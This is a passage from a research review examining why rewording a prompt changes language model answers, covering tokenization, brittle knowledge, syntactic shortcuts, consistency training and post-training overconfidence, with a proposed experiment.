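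There is less evidence on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording. On the arithmetic questions in Shimgekar and colleagues' one-token test, Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% to 50% with a strongly abusive word in the prompt, while GPT-5-nano's stayed at about 95%. GPT-5-nano probably worked out the sum before giving its visible answer, since its score would otherwise be surprisingly high. But its accuracy on academic questions fell from 63% to 55%, so reasoning didn't protect it on every type of question.

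Free-form answers reduced the sensitivity of most models, perhaps because they let a model write out its reasoning, or because they let it respond to the odd word before answering the question. An experiment would have to vary reasoning and answer length separately to find out which matters more.

The user's language can also matter. Zhu and Yuan translated 30 of their conversations into Chinese and Japanese, and all three models they tested did worse. GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% in English, 90.0% in Chinese and 86.7% in Japanese. These differences amount to one or two conversations out of 30, so they are only weak evidence. Translation is also a bigger change than a regional dialect or a learner's English, so the result doesn't directly apply to people who write in either.

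## Why does a change of wording change the answer?

Rewording a prompt changes the sequence of tokens the model receives, so the model's output probabilities always shift a little. The shift is sometimes large enough to change the answer, for several possible reasons. A typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. The model may retrieve a fact more easily from some phrasings than from others. A sentence pattern can suggest the wrong subject, and a prompt may not make clear what kind of answer the user wants.

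### Words that break into unfamiliar tokens

Before a model reads a prompt, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Many tokenizers begin with single characters and join neighbouring pieces by following an ordered list of rules. Developers derive the rules from which pieces occur together most often in a large body of text. Suppose a very small tokenizer has five rules:

1. a + n → an
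2. t + r → tr
3. a + i → ai
4. tr + ai → trai
5. trai + n → train

The word "train" passes through "tr-ai-n" and "trai-n" and ends as a single token. Only the first two rules apply to the typo "trian", so it ends as three tokens, "tr", "i" and "an". Real tokenizers work the same way, with many thousands of rules.

A model that has learned about trains mostly from text where the word is one token must recognise these three pieces as the same word. It can often do so because web text contains many typos. Capital letters and spaces can also change the tokens, which is one way layout could affect an answer.

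Split words can't be the whole explanation, though. Shimgekar and colleagues found that adding a correctly spelled word such as "banana" after a question lowered accuracy, even though the question itself didn't change. A typo also changes both the spelling and the tokens. Forcing the tokenizer to split a correctly spelled word would separate the two effects.

### Facts that depend on the phrasing

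Earlier research had found that a simple classifier can often separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, examined whether this still works after superficial changes to the statements. They tested ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on statements from four sets of questions and facts. They added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish.

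The researchers trained new classifiers on the altered statements for each kind of change, because a classifier trained only on unaltered statements might have failed on altered ones even if the model still represented the facts well.

They measured how unfamiliar the statements were by their perplexity:

perplexity = e<sup>average penalty per token</sup>.

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training text is public, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that text.

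For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96 when simple facts kept their original wording. They became less accurate as typos or changes to punctuation or word order raised the statements' perplexity. The same happened with questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. The size of the decline is harder to establish, because the paper gives slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, set of questions and type of classifier.

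Unfamiliar phrasing doesn't explain every result. Translation hardly changed the perplexity but weakened the signal more than the other changes, while negation didn't weaken it. Subjects with more familiar wording were not always more robust. The signal for American history declined sharply, while the signal for electrical engineering held up well even though its original wording was less familiar. Adding more text about a subject may therefore not be enough to make a model's knowledge of it robust.

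These experiments show that rewording weakens a signal inside the model, but not that the model uses this signal when it answers. Haller and colleagues think fragile knowledge is probably a key reason test scores are fragile, but they don't rule out other causes.

A conversation can also make a fact harder to retrieve while the fact remains in the weights. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. They contradicted the model until it accepted a particular false answer, saved the conversation, and asked the question again with different versions of the history. Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The final question and the weights were the same, so the earlier text must have caused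 the difference. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in this test, the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Rewording the question had no clear effect. After milder disagreement, Llama answered correctly in 24 of 47 cases with the original wording and 29 of 47 with a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. But this test was unlikely to find facts that the model could recall in only one wording, because the researchers had included only questions it could already answer in two. How they expressed the disagreement mattered more. Twelve versions of the contradiction had noticeably different effects, and Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the pressure came in successive messages than when it came all at once at the end.

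### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

If questions about one subject often have the same grammatical form, a model may learn to use the form as a clue to the subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this by fine-tuning three OLMo 2 models on a controlled set of 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of link, such as the link between a place and its country, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording was otherwise neutral, for example "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

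The table shows how often the models completed a statement with the answer they had learned. The examples are simpler than the statements used in training.

| Version | Example | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | Where is Paris located? | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Opposite or conflicting meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 90% | 93% |
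| Nonsense with the same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Wording trained for another kind of link | The pattern used for genres | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The models almost ignored changes in meaning when the sentence kept its pattern and still read fluently. But they usually failed on nonsense with the same pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was not typical.

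The last two rows distinguish the effect of a learned link to a subject from the effect of unfamiliar wording. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 84% of paraphrases correctly, so it could handle new grammar, but it answered only 40% correctly when the wording followed a pattern it had learned for a different kind of link. Both changes caused large losses for the smallest model, so its results are less informative.

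This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers created the link between pattern and subject. But the neutral wording made the shortcut unusually useful. A sentence saying that a writer "has an association with" something could end with a birthplace, an occupation or a language, and the pattern might be the only clue to which one completed the training example. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn such shortcuts, but not how often they learn them from ordinary training text.

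Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using instructions for judging the sentiment of short posts. They classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. When they replaced words in an instruction with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with familiar patterns and 36% with the others. This comparison can't identify the cause, because a model sensitive to wording for any other reason would also do better on near-copies of prompts that had already worked. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model's training data included these instructions.

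### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Some prompts don't state what the model should do. For example, a researcher who wants the word "positive" or "negative" might give the model a film review followed by "Answer:". The model could reasonably continue with a summary or more details about the film. Small changes of wording then have a large influence on the answer, because nothing else indicates which continuation is appropriate.

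*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible answers. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with greedy decoding, and scored them both by probability and by searching their text for a permitted answer. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between prompts in brackets.

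| Model | Task | Scoring | Minimal prompts | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Film reviews | Probability | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Academic questions | Probability | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Academic questions | Probability | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Film reviews | Probability | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
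| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Film reviews | Text | 4.1% (3.6) | 72.7% (21.3) |

On the academic questions, clear instructions removed nearly all the variation between prompts. In the fourth row, they lowered accuracy and increased variation. On a news-sorting task, clear instructions did worse than minimal prompts for every model when scored by probability. In the last row, minimal prompts varied less only because almost all of them failed.

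Examples also helped define the task. Adding two solved examples per answer to the minimal prompts raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's accuracy on academic questions from 51.2% to 66.7% and reduced the standard deviation from 20.7 to 2.4. Examples also raised the base version's accuracy on film reviews, but made its results vary more. Because the researchers changed the prompts deliberately and kept the models and questions the same, these results show that unclear prompts cause some of the variation. They don't separate the effect of stating the task from that of listing the permitted answers.

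Pecher and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that unclear prompts changed the activations only slightly until the final layers. A model could have much of the information needed to classify a review and still fail to write the right label. Haller and colleagues did find that rewording weakens the internal signal of truth, but they altered the statement the model had to judge, while Pecher's team altered the instructions around an unchanged text. A misspelled fact and an unclear request could easily cause problems in different parts of the model.

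### What tracing activations can show

Shimgekar and colleagues studied how added words affect the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced parts of each model with approximate copies that break its activity into features, some of which respond to a recognisable word or idea. They measured how active each feature was and how much it contributed to the predicted answer. They called the quarter of features whose activity varied least across prompts "core" and the quarter whose activity varied most "variant".

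On school science questions, adding a strongly abusive word raised the average activity of variant features by 163% and their influence by 70%, while the activity of core features fell by 39% and their influence by 24%. The researchers suggest that extra words may divert computation from stable reasoning to features that respond to the wording.

The percentages make the effects look bigger than they were, as none was much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Part of the result was also guaranteed, because the team chose variant features for changing their activity when the prompt changed. Influence is a fairer test because the team didn't use it to choose the features. Across prompts, it changed by an average of 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 49% for variant ones. On the academic questions, however, it changed less for variant features than for core ones.

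The most active features often matched the added word, such as a "banana" feature for "banana". This is expected of any model that has read the word, whether or not the word affects its answer. Tracing shows only that certain activity occurs alongside wrong answers. To show cause, researchers would have to suppress the "banana" feature and see whether the right answer returns, or activate it on the original question and see whether the answer changes. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest such interventions as future work and warn against treating their traces as definitive causal explanations.

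*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yang and colleagues (2024) found parts of a model whose activity predicted whether it would give the same answer to two paraphrases. Shifting that activity towards its average for consistent pairs raised accuracy and reduced the variation between wordings. This is better evidence that internal activity affects consistency, because the researchers changed the activity directly, but it doesn't show how the rewording disturbed the model.

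### Training for the same answer

Training can also make models less sensitive to wording. Hejabi and colleagues developed a method that needs no correct answers, only several wordings of each question. The model answers every version, and the answer given to more than half of them becomes the training target. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

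loss = *λC* + *βD* + *wK*.

*C* is the average penalty on the majority answer across all wordings. *D* measures how much the probabilities differ among the wordings that most confidently produce that answer. *K* measures how far the remaining wordings are from the average of the confident ones. The weights *λ*, *β* and *w* set the importance of each term.

Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% for five wordings of a yes/no question. The majority answer is "yes", and *C* is 0.48. Half of that comes from the last wording, the only one that disagrees, so training pushes hardest on it. If the first two wordings count as the confident ones, *K* also pulls the other three towards 85%.

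The researchers tested the method on 11 sets of language tasks, with 4 to 15 wordings each. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two wordings gave the same answer rose from 67% to 78% on average. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. Training on *C* alone raised agreement by the same amount and F1 by 8.4 points, so the other two terms added little. An older method that pulled all wordings towards their average, without a majority vote, slightly reduced agreement.

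Some of the benefit carried over to wordings absent from training. The researchers held back five wordings for each of four datasets, and agreement on these generally rose as the model was trained on more of the others. Training on one dataset also raised agreement on another in 64 of 80 combinations. Across those combinations, F1 rose by 7.6 points on average, almost as much as when training and testing used the same dataset. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning something general, such as what form the answers should take.

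Sadrieh took questions with known answers and compared how different wordings of them affect the weights during training. For each wording, training computes a gradient, which determines how much to raise or lower every weight. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The 57% is well below chance, since ten wordings with random signs would conflict on 99.8% of the weights.

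Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES combines the gradients in three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the values to zero.
2. For each weight, find the direction with the greater total pull.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

If four wordings give a weight the values +4, +3, −1 and +0.1, and the first step removes +0.1, Prompt-TIES produces +3.5, the average of +4 and +3. An ordinary average of all four values would be about +1.5. A second version, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

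The two methods nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy, on 11 test sets whose tasks and prompts differed from those in the 48 training datasets. That result applies to the models with only 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, in which training could change every weight. For the 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained small add-ons instead. Mixing several wordings into ordinary training gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation between wordings.

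Sadrieh also tested a more direct consistency method, which adds a penalty whenever two wordings of a question produce different probabilities. Its effects did not carry over to the new tasks. This does not necessarily conflict with the transfer that Hejabi and colleagues found, because they trained and tested within a group of related tasks, while Sadrieh trained on other kinds of task and used the same 11 datasets only for testing.

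All of these methods process each question several times. Prompt-TIES also stores a separate gradient for every wording, so ten wordings need ten times as much memory for gradients, although this can be spread across several chips. Training with many wordings took six to ten hours per model, using one high-end chip for the small models and four for the larger ones.

### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

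A majority vote can choose the wrong answer. In the yes/no example, if the right answer is "no", training makes the one correct version wrong as well. Hejabi and colleagues found cases where agreement rose without a gain in F1.

| Model | Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Choosing the end of a story | 85.2% | 97.3% | 85.4 | 96.3 |
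| Qwen2.5-3B | Finding what a pronoun refers to | 74.3% | 75.2% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Same as above | 59.5% | 65.1% | 35.4 | 29.8 |

The method works best where the model is already mostly right, as with the story endings. Qwen had 85% agreement on word meanings but an F1 score of only 11.5, so its agreement didn't show that it was reliable. Using known answers as the target avoids this problem, but someone has to supply them.

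The measurements can also make consistent failure look like robustness. Sadrieh's main measure excludes questions that a model gets wrong in every wording, because they show no variation. If training makes a model fail every wording of a question it previously got right in some, that question is excluded too, and the model looks more robust. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy alongside the measure.

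A model may also learn to ignore changes that matter. In the earlier question about a train journey, replacing "14:10" with "14:01" changes the answer, even though the two times look alike. CoIN, one of the methods Sadrieh tested, is designed to prevent this by making the model's internal representations more similar for two wordings of the same question and less similar for different questions. But its gains also failed to carry over to new tasks.

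Hejabi and colleagues checked whether their training had blurred the differences between categories. On four sets of questions about whether one text follows from another, examples of the same category moved closer together, while the categories stayed at least as far apart as before. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens when a single digit or a "not" changes the right answer. A more direct test would be to give the trained model pairs of questions that differ only in such a detail and count how often it correctly changes its answer.

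## How do the causes act on one another?

Each stage of training starts from the probabilities that the previous stage produced, so one cause of unreliable behaviour can make another worse. In an invented example, the composer Ilva Tornquist's only opera premiered in Trieste, and a single sentence in a model's training text mentions it.

### One rare fact, from training text to answer

After pretraining, the base model assigns probability to both Trieste and Venice. It gives Trieste 60% when asked "Where did Tornquist's opera have its premiere?" but only 46% when asked "Which city first staged Tornquist's opera?", perhaps because the second wording is less like the sentence in its training data.

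Post-training then rewards right answers and gives no reward for "I don't know", so the model learns to put more probability on whichever answer is already more likely. Suppose this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.19, which raises the odds between the two cities to the power of 5.4. The probability of Trieste then rises to 90% for the premiere question and falls to 30% for the staging question.

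| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Trieste, premiere question | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of Trieste, staging question | 46% | 30% |
| Chance that two runs of the same question agree | 51% | 70% |
| Chance that one run of each question agree | 49% | 34% |
| Total variance | 0.249 | 0.240 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.244 | 0.150 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.005 | 0.090 |

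A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. After post-training, the model is right 60% of the time on average, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance within wordings is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The variance between wordings is 0.3² = 0.09, because each wording's success rate is 0.3 from the average.

Post-training has hardly changed the total variation, but it has moved more than a third of it from repeated runs to differences in wording. The model now answers the same prompt more consistently but is more sensitive to rewording. It has also become harder to check. A system that searches the web whenever the leading answer has a probability below 65% would have looked up both of the base model's answers. After post-training, the leading answers have probabilities of 90% and 70%, so the system looks up neither.

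The evidence for each step is uneven:

1. The fact appears once and may fade. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted new facts into the training of OLMo, an open model. For paraphrased facts, its estimates imply that the benefit would vanish after roughly 90 billion to 1.1 trillion further tokens. The insertion is experimental, but the date of forgetting is an extrapolation.
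2. The base model spreads its probability. The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues support this, since base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated.
3. Rewards favour an answer over an abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues showed this by changing the penalty for wrong answers in otherwise similar training runs. They used logic puzzles, so applying the result to rare facts is an inference.
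4. Two wordings bring out different answers. Many experiments show that rewording can do this. That post-training widens the gap in the way the table shows is an inference from arithmetic.
5. No later check corrects the answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tried several checks on wrong answers that a small Llama 3 assistant had given with at least 95% confidence. A vote among ten samples removed 6.8% of these errors. Asking the model to review its answer removed 4.9%, but also lost almost a fifth of the right answers.

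These results come from different models and tasks, so the complete chain remains an inference even where the separate steps have good support.

### Asking one question in several wordings

If wording hides part of a model's uncertainty, asking the question in several ways should reveal it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. They kept the number of sampled answers fixed and varied how many paraphrases of the question those answers came from.

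To measure uncertainty, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. They added up the variance of each number across the answers. This total splits into variation within and between wordings, as in the opera example. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure doesn't sort answers into separate groups, so it can reflect that two answers are partly alike.

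The table shows how well the measure separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) with 12 answers per question.

| Model | Questions | 12 answers to one wording | Two answers to each of six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
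| Llama 2 chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Cox and colleagues learned more from rewording a question than from asking it again in the same words. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers to six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, slightly higher than twelve answers to a single wording. Rewording didn't reduce accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved the AUROC only by making the answers worse. A higher AUROC doesn't show that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, although the researchers describe these results as better calibration.

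Paraphrasing clearly helped the chat version of Llama 2, which was also trained on human preferences, but hardly helped the base version. Variation between wordings also made up a larger share of the total variation in the chat version's answers. With two wordings and six answers to each, the share was 38% for the chat version and 34% for the base version on TriviaQA, and 32% and 26% on Natural Questions. According to the paper, sampling alone would produce a share of about 17% if wording had no effect, so both versions were sensitive to wording.

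Cox and colleagues conclude that models trained on human preferences are particularly sensitive to prompts. One pair of models from 2023 is weak evidence for a general claim, and Llama 2 Chat had also been fine-tuned on examples. The share of variance between wordings can also rise without wording having a greater effect. In the opera example, reducing the variance within wordings from 0.15 to 0.05 would raise that share from 37.5% to 64%, although the variance between wordings would stay the same.

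The experiment shows that answers to only one wording of a prompt can understate a model's uncertainty. It doesn't establish that sensitivity to wording causes the miscalibration, because the researchers changed how they sampled the model, not the model itself.

More recent results are mixed. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), paraphrases left a model's estimates within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases, though changing the order of the evidence had a larger effect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the confidence models state in words is fairly stable when the prompt changes, but less so in smaller models. Stable confidence can still be miscalibrated. For example, a model that states 80% confidence for both opera questions is underconfident on one and badly overconfident on the other.

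### What changes at each stage of training

Some developers release a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can see when a property changes. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to the four versions of Tülu 3, which started from Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
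|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with a verifier | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, but confident right answers also rose almost fourfold, so much of the change is a general increase in confidence. The last column is more informative, because it shows that high confidence became a less reliable sign of a right answer. Even 13% doesn't prove overconfidence, since an answer of three tokens at 95% each has an overall probability of only 86%.

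The paper's exact figures also need caution, because it gives 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model in different places, and its tables conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) independently supports the direction of the effect. It found Llama 3.1 8B well calibrated after pretraining and overconfident after post-training, using multiple-choice questions, which largely avoid the problem of answer length.

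For models that reason in writing, it also matters at what point researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it reasoned, but its confidence in the completed reasoning was the best guide to which answers to trust.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Olmo 3 7B at different stages of post-training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the reasoning version, fine-tuning on examples removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the later stages changed little. In the ordinary assistant, fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety and preference training removed another 23%. Both versions ended with a little over a third of the original variety.

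The researchers attribute the difference in timing to the training data, because the reasoning examples came from only two other models, while the assistant learned from a broader mixture. Some of the loss of variety was desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers. Olmo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the training had changed little on school mathematics, where these models were right in 49% to 61% of attempts, compared with 56% for the base model.

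Sensitivity to wording can increase or decrease. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase. They called a problem fragile if a model solved it in at least one wording but not in all three.

| Model | Fragile: base model | Fragile: after the researchers' fine-tuning | Fragile: version released by the developer |
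|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 77% | 54% | 56% |

The percentages are shares of the problems that the model solved at least once. Post-training seems to have made the Qwen models much more robust, but greater ability could produce the same pattern. Even if wording had no effect, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve a given paraphrase within 16 attempts 56% of the time, and about 81% of the problems it solved would look fragile. At a 20% chance per attempt, only 8% would. Li and colleagues would need to compare problems with similar success rates to separate robustness from ability.

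Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the same models before and after fine-tuning on a single task, judging whether a passage answers a search query. The standard deviation of scores across paraphrased instructions fell by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but showed no clear change in the 8-billion-parameter model. On a product-search task, the 8-billion model seemed to become more sensitive to wording when scored on the answers it wrote, but not when scored by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. By contrast, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventional instruction tuning often left models more sensitive than their base versions.

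The opera example suggests how both results could be true. If a base model gives the right answer 90% probability in one wording and 75% in another, the same sharpening raises both above 99%, and the gap almost disappears. Sharpening widens the gap when the wordings favour different answers, and can also widen it when one wording leaves the answers almost tied. For example, 60% and 52% become about 90% and 61%. Post-training could therefore make a model less sensitive to wording on things it knows fairly well and more sensitive on obscure facts. This pattern fits Choi's relevance task and the trivia questions in *Mapping from Meaning*, but the studies also differ in their models and measures.

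Comparisons between training stages can't show which part of the training caused a change in behaviour, because the data and the method change together. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of four versions of OLMo 2. In that comparison, failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 with fine-tuning and changed little after that.

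### Changing one cause and measuring another

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues suspected that DPO makes models overconfident because its loss keeps falling as the preference for the chosen answer grows, so training keeps increasing that preference. They capped how far the preference could grow, with a lower cap for prompts on which the original model was uncertain.

The ceiling reduced confident errors in Mistral 7B by only 2% after one pass through the preference data. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling. Accuracy was also higher with the ceiling (47.6% against 43.8%), but that explains only part of the difference, because the share of errors that were confident fell from 19% to 13%. The experiment therefore supports a causal link between prolonged preference training and misplaced confidence.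 It provides less evidence about ordinary training runs, because the ceiling made little difference after one pass. The researchers didn't test whether the ceiling changed sensitivity to wording.

Contradictory labels could similarly limit how strongly a model prefers one answer. If 20% of annotators pick the worse of two answers, the DPO penalty is lowest at a limited preference for the better one, as calculated earlier. Random label noise might therefore reduce overconfidence while also slowing learning. This is only an inference from the formula, and it wouldn't apply to a pair whose only label is wrong, because no other label contradicts it.

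Preference data can also affect how a model responds to its input. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models relied more on a supplied text when it had certain features, such as sharing many words with the question. Fine-tuning on examples introduced these sensitivities. DPO then reduced them in some models and strengthened one in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of the change broadly matched whether the chosen or the rejected answers in the preference data had more of the feature. This evidence comes from comparing models trained on different preference datasets, not from a controlled change to the data.

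Training for consistency across paraphrases can improve calibration. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained text classifiers to give paraphrases the same score, and calibration error fell by up to 40%. Accuracy also rose for most of the models, which could explain some of the improvement. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that answers and confidence varied less across paraphrases after similar training, in a test with 158 yes/no questions about medical images. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), rewarding similar answers to paraphrased questions raised accuracy even without a reward for correctness.

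Pinneri and Louizos also claim the reverse, that better calibration makes models more consistent, but their evidence for this is weaker. They rescaled the models' probabilities and found fewer changed labels within some ranges of confidence. But this rescaling never moves a probability across 50%, so it can't change any label, only move cases from one range of confidence to another.

### Common cause or causal chain?

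Low confidence and sensitivity to wording often occur together. *ProSA* (2024) found that the more confident a model was about a question, the less its answer depended on the prompt. Weak knowledge could produce both, so neither necessarily causes the other. A model that has barely learned where Tornquist's opera opened will divide its probability between cities, and small details of the prompt will decide which city is most probable. Gekhman and colleagues relied on this idea when they classed a fact as "maybe known" if greedy decoding got it right with only some sets of examples.

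The correlation also arises partly from the measures themselves. If the leading answer has a probability of 51% and its rival 49%, a small shift in the odds toward the rival can reverse their order. At 99% and 1%, the odds would have to change by a factor of 99 to reverse the order.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from their training data than across paraphrases of new ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that weak knowledge is the common cause, because a sentence can appear in the training data without the model learning much from it.

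Confident errors offer an easy way to test whether poor knowledge or low confidence makes a model sensitive to wording, because they combine poor knowledge with high confidence. When Huang and colleagues asked the same questions again at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral 7B repeated 68% of its confident errors and Qwen3 8B repeated 72%. A researcher could now reword those questions. If the answers changed far more often than they did between repeated runs, poor knowledge would seem to make a model sensitive to wording even when it is confident. If the answers mostly stayed the same, confidence would seem to keep them stable whether or not they are correct.

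A fuller experiment would control what the model knows. Researchers could invent several thousand facts, randomly assign each to appear 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, and add them to the pretraining data of an open base model. They would then train one copy of the model to give the same probabilities for every paraphrase of a question, without supplying any answers. A second copy would receive the same amount of training on only one wording of each question. The first copy's target should be the average probability across wordings, 60% for Trieste in the opera example, because training on the majority answer would itself raise confidence.

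The researchers would test both copies on invented facts whose questions they had left out of this last step. They would need two measurements that Lin (2027) distinguishes in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Test–retest reliability is how well a model's answers agree when the same prompt is run again, and parallel-forms reliability is how well its answers agree across prompts with the same meaning.

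If weak knowledge is the common cause, the model should be better calibrated and answer more consistently across wordings on facts that appeared more often. But among facts that appeared equally often, the copy trained for consistency should be no better calibrated than the other copy. If sensitivity to wording causes miscalibration, the copy trained for consistency should be better calibrated even where the two are equally accurate. A third copy, trained only to report its confidence accurately, would test whether miscalibration causes sensitivity to wording. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case the experiment would show how much of the link between sensitivity to wording and miscalibration remains when knowledge is equal.
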